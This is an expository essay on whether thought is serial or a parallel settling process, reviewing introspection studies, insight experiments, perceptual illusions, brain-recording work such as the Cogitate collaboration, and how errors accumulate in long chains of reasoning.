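Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe a woman who was wondering, when the beeper sounded, whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. She knew exactly what she was wondering, but she found no words, images or other symbols in the thought. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking. It resembles what some of the Würzburg subjects reported, and Hurlburt and Akhter estimate that it occurs in roughly a quarter of all waking moments. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) found it in about 22 per cent of the moments they sampled from 30 students, and inner speech in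 about 26 per cent. These are averages, and *Toward a phenomenology of inner speaking* reports that people differ greatly in how often they talk to themselves.

These figures weaken one common reason for thinking that thought is serial. Words have to come one at a time, so people who model thinking on inner speech naturally conclude that thinking is sequential too. But if inner speech is present in only about a quarter of moments, the order of its words can't be the order of thought in general. The woman's thought contained two alternatives and a question about them, and she did not experience going through these parts one by one.

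But a beep samples only one moment, so it cannot show whether the woman's question depended on her previous thought, or what her brain did in the second before she began to wonder. James's warning about the spinning top also applies, because a volunteer who was between two thoughts when the beeper sounded may report whichever thought they arrived at.

### Sudden solutions

The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead up to it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) quote this and several similar accounts as signs that creative people are aware of their solutions but not of how they produce them. Ericsson and Simon object that people often wrote such accounts many years after the event.

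Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, collected reports while people were still working. Every 15 seconds, a click told the participants to mark a three-centimetre line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the solution. Some of the problems were routine algebra, such as factorising x² + 6x + 9. Others were riddles that seem to need an insight. In one of these, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. (The answer is day 59.)

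Warmth tended to rise gradually in the minute before a correct answer to an algebra problem, but on insight problems it usually stayed low until the answer came. Before starting, people also ranked the five problems of each type by how likely they thought they were to solve them, and estimated their chances on each. They were bad at predicting their success on the insight problems.

| Measure | Algebra | Insight problems |
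|---|---|---|
| Share that people expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Share that they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Correlation of a person's own ranking with their success | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of the group's success rates with the person's success | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The last row shows that some riddles were harder than others. Metcalfe and Wiebe could use the group's results to predict which riddles a person would solve, but the person could hardly predict this themselves.

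The difference in warmth is real but moderate. The correlation of 0.35 in this experiment means that when the same person solved an algebra problem and a riddle, warmth rose more for the algebra problem about two times out of three, leaving out ties. An earlier experiment by Metcalfe found a clearer pattern. On 78 per cent of the problems people solved correctly, their ratings rose by no more than one point out of ten before the solution. Surprisingly, wrong answers were more likely than correct ones to follow a gradual rise.

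These results may not show that insight happens without step-by-step reasoning, although they are often read that way. Ratings were fifteen seconds apart, and at the rate that Zylberberg and colleagues propose for serial thought, a person could complete between 60 and 150 steps in that time. Metcalfe and Wiebe also chose riddles that needed little work apart from the insight. Once a solver thinks of running the lily problem backwards, a single step from day 60 gives the answer, and a one-step solution will seem sudden even if the process is serial.

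Settling does not obviously predict a sudden jump either. In a noiseless settling network, goodness rises with every change, so a person who could feel it would give steadily rising warmth ratings. To explain the flat ratings, a defender of settling has to assume that people can't feel how well a partial interpretation fits, or that the network settles quickly after a long wait for the right starting point. Either may be true, but the ratings provide no evidence for it.

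Metcalfe and Wiebe suggest using the sudden pattern to define insight. Insights would then be sudden by definition, and that definition may not match what people mean by the word. In *Intuitive feelings of warmth and confidence in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016), 51 people tried to work out 32 magic tricks and said which ones they had solved by insight. They were more confident about those solutions and more often right, but their warmth ratings had followed the same course as for the other solutions.

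Studies of people thinking aloud give a different picture. In 1937 Durkin recorded people solving block puzzles and found that earlier steps always led up to their sudden ideas. Ericsson and Simon take this as evidence that insight is gradual, but Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks cite it as evidence for insight processes that people cannot report. In their own 1993 experiments, thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems but not at analytical ones. If talking disrupts insight, the solutions Durkin recorded may not be typical. The two kinds of evidence are compatible in any case, since a person can have a series of useful thoughts without feeling any closer to the answer.

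### The reasons people give

People also explain their judgements and choices, and these explanations are often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, then asked them questions such as to name a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer; "ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to prompt "Tide". Memorising the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. When asked why they had given their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway.

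In another study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

The most systematic of these studies varied five facts in a job applicant's file, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her and estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Their estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible. People who had never read the file guessed the influences about as well as the readers did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had relied on a theory about what influences people rather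 than on observing their own thinking. However, each correlation rests on only five facts, and critics who reanalysed the data found signs that readers had some access to their own processes.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) cites it as a case where people's beliefs about how they act differ from how they actually act.

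Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but object to the conclusion. They argue that readers of one version of a file cannot remember how they would have reacted to another version, because they never made the comparison. Many of the questions also came too late or were easy to answer by guessing. They consider a report of what is in mind now much more reliable than an explanation of why something happened. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results. The choice-blindness experimenters asked participants for an explanation, the less reliable kind of report, and also showed them a misleading photograph.

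People's explanations of their choices can be accurate in favourable conditions. In the five studies of *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options with several features, such as homes to rent. They inferred from the choices how people had decided, then compared this with what people reported. The reports were more accurate than the judgements of informed observers, which suggests that people were not just applying a general theory of how people choose. But a person can know that rent mattered twice as much to them as location without knowing whether their brain weighed the two in turn or together.

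The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people make serious mistakes even about their current emotions, imagery and vision. For example, most people believe that they see a wide area clearly. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they find that they cannot identify it until it is close to the centre of their view. When people report seeing a whole scene at once, they may be describing the scene more accurately than their experience of it. James had warned that people make a similar mistake when they try to describe a thought and instead describe the things it is about.

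### From the report to the process

Even perfectly accurate reports would leave the dispute open. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Miller's view that only the result of thinking appears in consciousness, not the process. If that is right, a thought will seem to arrive whole whether the brain produced it by serial reasoning or parallel settling.

A classic experiment by Norman Maier shows that people can fail to report what influenced their thinking. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Ericsson and Simon point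 out that the people who described the solution as coming in one step did not remember the hint, while everyone who described several steps did. An idea that seems to come all at once may therefore have earlier causes that the thinker missed or forgot.

Practice creates the same uncertainty about whether unreported steps still occur. As a skill becomes automatic and perhaps ten times faster, people gradually stop reporting the steps they reported as beginners. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster without displaying its intermediate results. In their account, the steps still occur but are hidden. Smolensky's network instead learns to go straight from the situation to the action, with no steps in between. Under either account, an expert would say that the answer just comes.

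Inferring a serial process from a sequence of thoughts has the opposite weakness. As with the multiplication, reporting thoughts in order does not show how each one formed. Often the order does not even show that one thought depended on another. Someone who thinks of a dentist's appointment and then of lunch may have had both thoughts because it is nearly noon.

These reports also have a selection problem. Dehaene and Naccache write that genuine introspection exists in people but is "largely restricted to slow serial computations". If so, people will mostly observe serial thinking, however much parallel thinking goes on elsewhere. The way people explain their choices may add to the bias. In the detergent study, a word pair, a familiar box and a mother's habits could all have pushed a student towards Tide at once, but the student would probably give only one reason.

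### Order, duration and mixed states

Introspection is still good evidence about the order of thoughts if they are a second or more apart and people report them as they occur. A mistake that carries over from one reported result to the next can also show that the later thought used the earlier one.

Reports are much less useful for judging duration. Woodworth cited a study in which people did not know how long they had spent on unplanned spells of thinking about a problem, even though such spells last far longer than a single conscious content. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a content lasts tens of milliseconds or half a second, because describing it takes longer than either.

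The absence of mixed states is harder to assess. People who look at a Necker cube usually report one orientation or the other, not a blend, as we would expect if competing interpretations exclude each other. But if a network took 0.3 seconds to settle and then held its state for 0.5 seconds, it would be settling three-eighths of the time. If people seldom report blurred contents, the unsettled periods may be unconscious or much shorter than this. People may also fail to notice them, or describe them as clearer than they were.

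Some incomplete states do last long enough to describe. In James's example, a person trying to recall a forgotten name is conscious of a gap, which is definite enough that they immediately reject any wrong name someone suggests. This could be the unclear impression that Rumelhart and colleagues expected from slow settling, when some constraints are active but no complete pattern has formed. Ericsson and Simon describe the same situation as a search in which one cue leads to another, sometimes for minutes, until the person recalls the name. The person can report the cues and the feeling of the gap, but not what happens in the few hundred milliseconds between one cue and the next.

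## Experiments on perception and recordings from the brain

Experiments can follow what happens in the few hundred milliseconds before a content becomes conscious, which introspection can't. Researchers can change one part of a picture or a sentence and see whether the rest of the percept changes with it. They can also use electrodes to find out which brain areas respond first and whether later areas influence earlier ones.

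A result favours settling only if a serial mechanism would not also produce it. The strongest serial rival is a threshold mechanism, a one-way version of the competition that Zylberberg and colleagues described. Signals pass forwards through successive stages, and the first interpretation to gather enough evidence at the last stage becomes the conscious content. It gives definite answers and can use any context that reaches the last stage in time, so this mechanism predicts many of the effects people cite as evidence for settling.

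### Context in reading and listening

People identify a letter more accurately when it is part of a word. In 1969 Gerald Reicher briefly showed people a word such as WORK, a jumbled string such as OWRK or the letter K alone. He then covered it with a mask and asked whether the letter in that position had been D or K. People did best with whole words, even though knowing the first three letters could not help them guess, since WORD and WORK are both words. James McClelland and David Rumelhart reproduced this word-superiority effect in 1981 in a network with units for strokes, letters and words. A partly active unit for WORK sends activation back to the units for its four letters, which makes the K unit more active than it would be if K were shown alone.

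A serial reader could show the same advantage without any feedback. If people recognise WORK before the mask wipes out the letters, they can infer that it ended in K. Reicher's choice of letters prevents them from guessing the K from WOR, but not from inferring it from the whole word.

Context can also fill in a missing sound. In 1970 Richard Warren replaced an "s" in a recording of the word "legislatures" with a cough. Nineteen of his 20 listeners said that no sound was missing, and the other picked the wrong sound. In a later version, listeners heard "It was found that the _eel was on the" with a cough before "eel", followed by "axle", "shoe", "orange" or "table". They tended to hear "wheel", "heel", "peel" or "meal" respectively, although the deciding word came after the cough.

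A threshold mechanism could use context to restore a missing speech sound by waiting for the end of the sentence. In 1981, Arthur Samuel tried to separate what people hear from what they decide they heard. He either replaced a speech sound with noise or added noise to it, and asked listeners which he had done. They found the difference harder to detect in real words than in invented ones, which suggests that knowing the word changes the sound people hear. Putting the word in a sentence where it was predictable mostly made listeners more likely to say that the sound was intact, so the sentence seems to have affected their judgement more than their hearing.

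Brain recordings strengthen the evidence from phonemic restoration. In 2016 Matthew Leonard and colleagues played patients words in which noise hid one sound, so that the same recording could be heard as "faster" or "factor". The auditory cortex responded to the noise much as it would to the sound that the patient reported hearing. Earlier activity in the left frontal cortex predicted which word the patient would report. A mechanism in which signals only move forwards does not explain why expecting a particular word would change the auditory cortex's response.

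Prior knowledge does not always affect activity in visual areas. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 articles based on electrodes inside the human skull. One experiment it describes used degraded pictures. People found a picture more visible if it was less degraded or if they had seen a clear version beforehand. Six of seven recording sites in higher visual areas responded to the quality of the picture, but none responded to the earlier exposure. If knowing the picture had helped these areas settle, their activity should have changed. However, the earlier exposure may have changed only what people reported, not what they saw.

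### Ambiguous figures and binocular rivalry

When a Necker cube reverses, all its corners change depth together. Similar links can hold between separate figures. In 1983, Vilayanur Ramachandran and Stuart Anstis showed viewers many sets of dots at once, each of which could appear to jump either horizontally or vertically. Viewers saw all the sets move in the same direction and switch together. A threshold mechanism that processed each set independently would often produce different results for different sets. It could avoid this by making one decision for the whole display, but only if something had already grouped the sets.

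In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and people see the two pictures alternately, usually for a few seconds each, though the durations vary a lot. How often people see a mixture depends largely on the size of the pictures. They see only one picture at a time nearly always when the pictures are less than about one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, but can see patchworks of both for half the time or more when the pictures are several degrees across.

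In 1996 Ilona Kovács and colleagues cut up a picture of a monkey's face and a picture of text and gave each eye a jumble of pieces from both. Viewers sometimes saw a complete monkey, so pieces shown to different eyes must have become visible together. Hugh Wilson, Randolph Blake and Sang-Hun Lee showed in 2001 that a picture coming back into view often starts at one spot and spreads across the other picture like a wave, at a few degrees per second. This looks like a settling network in which neighbouring units support each other, but slow enough for viewers to see it happen. A mechanism that chose between two complete pictures would not explain the patchworks or waves.

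The durations are less informative. Noise can push a network from one stable state to another, which explains why the durations vary. But a counter that switched pictures after a fixed number of random events would produce a distribution of roughly the same shape.

Brain activity changes well before people report a switch. Stockart and colleagues describe neurons at the side of the visual cortex whose firing predicted which picture people would see next, as early as 1.5 seconds before the report. Some neurons in the frontal lobes predicted switches even earlier than neurons in the temporal lobe did. Pressing a button takes only about half a second, so most of this activity probably precedes the conscious change. The frontal lobes also seem to help cause switches. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* (2026) reports that people with stroke damage in the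 lower frontal lobe had fewer spontaneous switches, even after the researchers controlled for effects of reporting. These findings would fit either a slow build-up of evidence towards a frontal threshold or a settling network that includes frontal areas.

### Colour phi

A later event can change how people perceive an earlier one. In the colour phi experiments of Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau, a red spot appears for about 150 milliseconds. After a gap of about 50 milliseconds, a green spot appears nearby. As *The Logic of Appearance* recounts, people see a single spot that moves and turns from red to green about halfway across. According to *Postdiction*, the colour usually seems to change abruptly.

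The green spot appears 200 milliseconds after the red one, yet people seem to see green before the moving spot reaches the green spot's position. They can't have settled on that percept before the green spot appeared unless they guessed what was coming.

One explanation is that the brain waits before settling on a percept. *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* describes a proposal by Farshad Moradi and Shinsuke Shimojo that a sudden change starts a wait of about 80 milliseconds, during which the brain collects information. If the disappearance of the red spot starts the wait, it ends at 230 milliseconds, when the green spot has been visible for 30 milliseconds. Another explanation is that people first experience two separate spots, and the brain then replaces that memory with one of a moving spot. Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* that there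 is no fact about which of these happens, because both lead to the same reports.

Other accounts explain colour phi differently. *Retrospective Inference as a Form of Bounded Rationality* treats it as an example of the brain revising its beliefs about the recent past within a limited window. Bachmann (2013), in *Neurobiological Mechanisms Behind the Spatiotemporal Illusions of Awareness*, prefers perceptual retouch. On this theory, the content of a stimulus reaches the cortex quickly but becomes conscious only with the help of a slower signal through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The red spot's slow signal can then arrive in time to act on the green spot's content.

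In *The color phi phenomenon*, Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) found the effect in an artificial recurrent network they had not trained to produce it. They concluded that colour phi may simply be a by-product of how such systems process changing input, and that it has nothing to do with consciousness in itself.

The network shows that a settling system does not need a separate component that waits. But a serial program could also store the flashes for a quarter of a second, classify them as a single object, compute its path and then assign the colours. Colour phi is evidence only against mechanisms that finish each moment's percept before the next input arrives.

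### Joining colours to shapes

The best-known serial theory in vision is Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, which she and Garry Gelade published in 1980. People find a red letter among green ones equally fast however many green ones there are. When the target is a combination of colour and shape, such as a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, each extra letter adds about 30 milliseconds to the search if the target is present and more than 60 if it is absent. This is roughly what we would expect if people checked the letters one by one and, on average, found the target halfway through. Treisman proposed that the brain registers colours and shapes in parallel on separate maps, and that attention then selects one place at a time and joins the features it finds there.

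Feature integration theory predicts that people will join features wrongly when they can't pay attention to each object. In 1982 Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people a row of coloured letters with a digit at each end, and told them to concentrate on the digits. In about a third of the trials, people reported a letter in the colour of another letter. These errors are called illusory conjunctions. A patient known as R.M., who had damage to both parietal lobes, made such errors even when he could look at the letters for several seconds.

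The room network had the same problem with coloured beds and sofas. Treisman's theory solves it by processing one object at a time, so the coherence of an object depends on a serial operation. However, checking one letter does not require the result of checking another. Steps depend on each other only within an object, where attention has to select a place before joining the features there.

The search times do not prove even this much, because parallel searches with a limited capacity can produce them too, as Townsend showed. Illusory conjunctions are also ambiguous, because a parallel network that represents positions imprecisely would sometimes assign a letter's colour to its neighbour. According to *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception*, people who watch a rapid stream of items also combine features of items that appeared one after another. We would expect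 such errors if attention selects too long a stretch of time, but also if a network is still settling on one item when the next arrives.

### All-or-none awareness

A settling network with two stable states should end up in one or the other, without stopping in between. One way to test this is with the attentional blink, in which people who identify one target in a rapid stream often miss a second that appears 100 to 600 milliseconds later. They usually see the second target if it immediately follows the first.

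In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene asked people to rate the visibility of the second target, a word, on a continuous scale, but people used the scale in an all-or-none way. During the attentional blink, they either identified the word as well as they did at other times or did not detect it at all. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* (2025) found that the blink reduces people's sensitivity to the target and leaves their bias towards particular answers unchanged, so people do not seem to miss the word simply because they become more cautious.

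In 2003, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux explained the attentional blink with a network model of the global workspace. In the model, the first target sustains a loop of activity between lower and higher areas. While this loop lasts, it inhibits the second target, whose activity fades in the lower areas without spreading. Because activity either sustains itself or dies away, the model predicts an all-or-none pattern.

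A serial mechanism also predicts that pattern. If only one item at a time can enter working memory, the second has to wait, and it may have faded by the time the first is finished. The two accounts differ on where the threshold comes from. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005) describes a related model in which feedback connections produce the threshold. When these connections were weakened, a stimulus had to last longer to ignite the network. When they were disabled, ignition failed and activity lasted only in proportion to the stimulus. A one-way mechanism would keep working without feedback, but researchers can't test this by switching off all the feedback in a person's brain.

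Awareness is not always all-or-none. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists studies in which people often chose intermediate ratings for masked words, masked shapes, moving dots and faint stripes. One follow-up study found intermediate ratings even for words during the attentional blink. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard (2006) also challenged the 2004 result by comparing different ways of asking people to report what they saw.

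Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, propose that awareness of simple features such as colour is graded, whereas awareness of meaning is all-or-none. A network could behave this way if it had many closely spaced stable states for colours and a few well-separated ones for words. But a threshold mechanism could also pass on a graded estimate of a colour and a definite choice of a word.

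What weak experiences are like may tell us more than how many there are. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* found signs that a faintly experienced figure is unclear as a whole rather than a collection of fragments. This is closer to the fuzzy impressions that Rumelhart and colleagues expected from slow settling, whereas a process that assembled the figure part by part should leave some parts clear and others missing. However, the conclusion depends on the study having no serious confounds. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* raises a more general problem, which is that rating scales cannot show whether someone who reports a "brief glimpse" is dimly aware of the picture or fully aware of a poor image.

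### The feedforward sweep and the signals that return

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme divides the brain's response to a picture into two phases. A feedforward sweep starts in the primary visual cortex after about 40 milliseconds and reaches most visual areas within about 100. Activity becomes recurrent when areas that have responded send signals back to earlier ones. Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that feedforward activity is always unconscious and that recurrent activity within the visual areas is enough for phenomenal consciousness. In this theory, recurrent activity that extends to the frontal lobes adds access consciousness.

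Part of Lamme's evidence comes from monkeys looking at a textured square on a textured background. Cells in the primary visual cortex at first respond equally to the square and the background. From about 100 milliseconds, they respond more strongly if their small part of the picture belongs to the square. A cell can't detect this by itself, because it receives input from only a tiny area. Lamme and his colleagues found that the extra response disappeared under anaesthesia and was missing when monkeys failed to notice the square.

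A one-way threshold mechanism does not predict that early cells will change their responses in this way. A defender of the mechanism could add a signal that returns to the visual cortex after the decision and directs attention to the square. But the decision would have to come well before ignition, which usually begins at about 250 milliseconds.

Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested feedback more directly in 2001. They stimulated an area that processes motion with a magnetic pulse, which made people see a moving flash. A second pulse, to the primary visual cortex, usually weakened or abolished the flash if it followed the first by about 5 to 45 milliseconds. Since the activity started in the motion area, the result suggests that people became conscious of the flash only if signals returned to the primary visual cortex. This is some of the strongest evidence against a purely one-way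 process, although a simple flash has few parts to make consistent.

For words, conscious and unconscious processing differ across more of the brain. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) reports recordings from ten patients with implanted electrodes. Masked words activated many areas, mostly within 300 milliseconds, but without coordination between distant areas. Gaillard and colleagues interpret this as a feedforward wave that quickly fades. Visible words also produced longer-lasting activity and more synchrony between distant areas.

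### Ignition and bifurcation

During the attentional blink, the brain's electrical response is at first the same whether or not people see the second word. In a lecture, Dehaene (2026) showed recordings from 2005 in which waves over the visual cortex at 96 and 180 milliseconds did not differ between seen and unseen words. The responses diverged suddenly at about 270 milliseconds, and the waves at 436 and 576 milliseconds were all-or-none.

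An average response that rises steeply with the strength of a stimulus does not prove that single responses are all-or-none. Suppose the brain's response to a sound is either 0 or 10. If a faint sound produces the high response half the time, the average is 5, the same as if every response were 5, but the responses vary more. Their standard deviation is 5 when the two responses are equally common and 3 when one of them occurs 90 per cent of the time. If responses are all-or-none, variability should therefore peak for sounds that people hear about half the time.

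Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, tested whether brain responses vary most for sounds near the threshold of hearing. They played vowels in noise to 20 people while recording from their scalps. For sounds near the threshold, the listeners' ratings of audibility formed two clusters, one near zero and the other above the middle of the scale. Starting about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a vowel began, brain responses varied most for these sounds. From 250 to 700 milliseconds, a model in which responses split between high and low activity, called a bifurcation, fitted the recordings better than a model with graded responses.

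The split also appeared when people did not have to respond to the sounds. In another session, the same people heard the sounds while doing unrelated tasks, and the researchers sometimes asked what was on their minds. Brain activity from 250 to 700 milliseconds after a sound predicted whether they would say they had been thinking about it. The P300, a well-known late brain wave, disappeared in this session, but other late activity remained.

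Studies of vision give less support to late ignition. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) found that early, brief signals did not depend on reporting, while late, persistent signals did. Stockart and colleagues conclude that visual areas respond to consciously perceived stimuli even when people do not prepare a report, but that the role of the frontal lobes remains uncertain. They also found that the estimated onset of conscious processing in higher visual areas ranged from under 100 to over 300 milliseconds, so it does not always start at 250 milliseconds.

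Sergent and colleagues' recordings also contain signs of both stages and stability. They trained a program to detect from brain activity at one moment whether there had been a sound, then tested it on other moments. In the first 250 milliseconds, it worked only within a window of about 50 milliseconds, which suggests a series of short stages. Later it worked across about 200 milliseconds, as we would expect if the brain had reached a fairly stable pattern. These results fit either a feedforward sweep followed by settling or a series of stages ending in a threshold and a broadcast.

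### Building up to a threshold

Pereira, Megevand and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring*, developed the threshold mechanism in detail. They recorded single neurons in the parietal lobe of a patient who pressed a key on feeling a faint vibration at the wrist. Of 186 neurons, 81 responded differently to vibrations the patient felt and those the patient missed. In 14 of these, activity built up at a rate related to how soon the patient responded. In a separate session, some neurons responded more to stronger vibrations even when the patient did not have to report anything.

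One model of how people detect a vibration adds up evidence over time while gradually losing what it has gathered. If the total reaches a threshold, the person feels the vibration. The distance between the highest total and the threshold determines the person's confidence. The model reproduced detection reports, confidence ratings and scalp recordings from 18 volunteers. It also explains how awareness can be all-or-none while confidence is graded.

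Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, applied the same idea to the feeling of having decided. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and indicated when they felt they had decided. Using only these times, the researchers could predict how accurately four of the five participants chose.

*Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues, 2026) found a similar build-up in ten patients who looked for faint striped patches. One group of recording sites responded briefly between 120 and 340 milliseconds, while activity in another built up between 230 and 490 milliseconds. The second group better predicted the scalp signals that distinguished seen from unseen patches. But the patients had to report every patch, and most of the scalp electrodes were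 near the front of the head, so the result may partly reflect preparation for the report.

In the 2021 experiments, when listeners did not hear a vowel, their late brain activity was the same however strong the vowel was. A simple accumulator should instead get closer to its threshold when the sound is stronger, even if it falls short. In Pereira and colleagues' patient, 16 of the 81 neurons did become more active after vibrations that the patient missed. Both views can explain these findings. If a threshold mechanism is at work, the parietal neurons could add up the evidence, with the late activity beginning only after the total reaches the threshold. A settling network could produce the same results if weak input activates a few units before the whole network returns to rest, as in Mathis and Mozer's model of masked words.

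### The Cogitate collaboration

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate collaboration tested two rival theories (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts influence one another as a whole. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed in advance what would count as a failure. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

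The 256 participants watched for a few targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who had epilepsy. All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment tested where and for how long the brain carries information about what people consciously see, rather than comparing conscious with unconscious perception.

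| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | At the back of the brain, with nothing added by the front | At the front as well | Category in both places, orientation reliably only at the back; the front added nothing |
| How long does activity last? | As long as the picture, at the back | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Information about category lasted at the back, but orientation faded; the front responded only when the picture appeared |
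| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither; another found brief links of both kinds |

A program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture lasted. Using electrodes at the front, it managed about 70 per cent for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. None of the 655 frontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts that workspace theory predicted. The analysis could detect such pairs, since it found them at ten sites in visual areas. Workspace theory also has to explain why the front carried no information about which particular face or object people saw.

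The greatest problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. This result is less secure, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. But information about which way a face was turned also faded after about half a second, even though the face stayed on the screen for up to 1.5 seconds.

That fading is also a problem for the settling view. If every conscious content needs a stable pattern, people should have stopped being conscious of the face's direction, unless the pattern involved too few cells to detect. Only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active throughout. A threshold mechanism fits the burst at the front of the brain when a picture appears, since it would register a new content once and pass it on. But it explains the lack of a second burst when the screen goes blank no better than workspace theory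 does, because a blank screen is also a new content. Defenders of the threshold mechanism could reply that people had no reason to attend to the blank screen.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next tests, which will use monkeys and mice. Workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens in these animals' brains when a stimulus disappears, so a missing second burst of activity would be weaker evidence against the theory than it was in people.

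Critics disagree about what the human results mean. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the main lesson is about the measurements, because several theories predict the same frontal activity, so neither finding nor missing it can single out one of them. The settling and threshold accounts face the same difficulty, since both can place their final stage in the frontal lobes. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen go further and say that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful, as Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

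Two members of the collaboration, the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, question the experiment's assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they argue that this assumption has led the field to an impasse. If experience is more irregular, people may not have been conscious of a face's direction for the whole 1.5 seconds, and researchers would not need to find a brain signal that lasted as long as the picture.

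## How people carry out long chains of reasoning

The experiments on perception deal with events that last at most a second or two. A proof or a legal judgment can take hours, and no single conscious content holds all of it, so something more than the coherence of each moment must keep such reasoning consistent.

The philosopher René Descartes saw memory as the weak point in long chains of reasoning. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in about 1628, he imagines someone who has worked out how a quantity A compares with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E. This person does not yet see how A compares with E, and must remember all four results to work it out. Descartes advised running through the series repeatedly, without a break, until memory has almost nothing left to do and the whole series seems present to the mind at once.

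The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought Descartes relied too heavily on single lines of argument. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he wrote that reasoning should resemble a cable rather than a chain. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable can be strong even if its fibres are very thin, provided there are enough of them and they are closely connected.

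### How errors build up

If any wrong step spoils the result, a long chain of reasoning is much less reliable than even its least reliable step. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has a 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, chance of completing 100 steps correctly. The chance falls below one half after 69 steps. If checking removes nine errors in ten, the error rate per step drops to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to about 90 per cent.

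The timing of checks also matters. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten wrong results and never rejects a right one, and the person redoes whatever fails it.

| Length of chain | No checks | One check at the end | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 37% | 85% | 90% |
| 500 steps | 0.7% | 6% | 60% |

For a chain of 100 steps, a single check at the end works nearly as well as checking throughout, though the person has to go through the chain 2.3 times on average. For 500 steps, a single check is almost useless, because so few attempts succeed that most of the results that pass are wrong.

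Descartes's repeated run-throughs can serve as checks too. If each step in a 100-step chain has a 1 per cent chance of error, and each review catches half of the remaining errors, three reviews raise the chance of a correct chain from 37 to 88 per cent. But this works only for slips, because someone who has misunderstood a rule will probably misapply it the same way each time.

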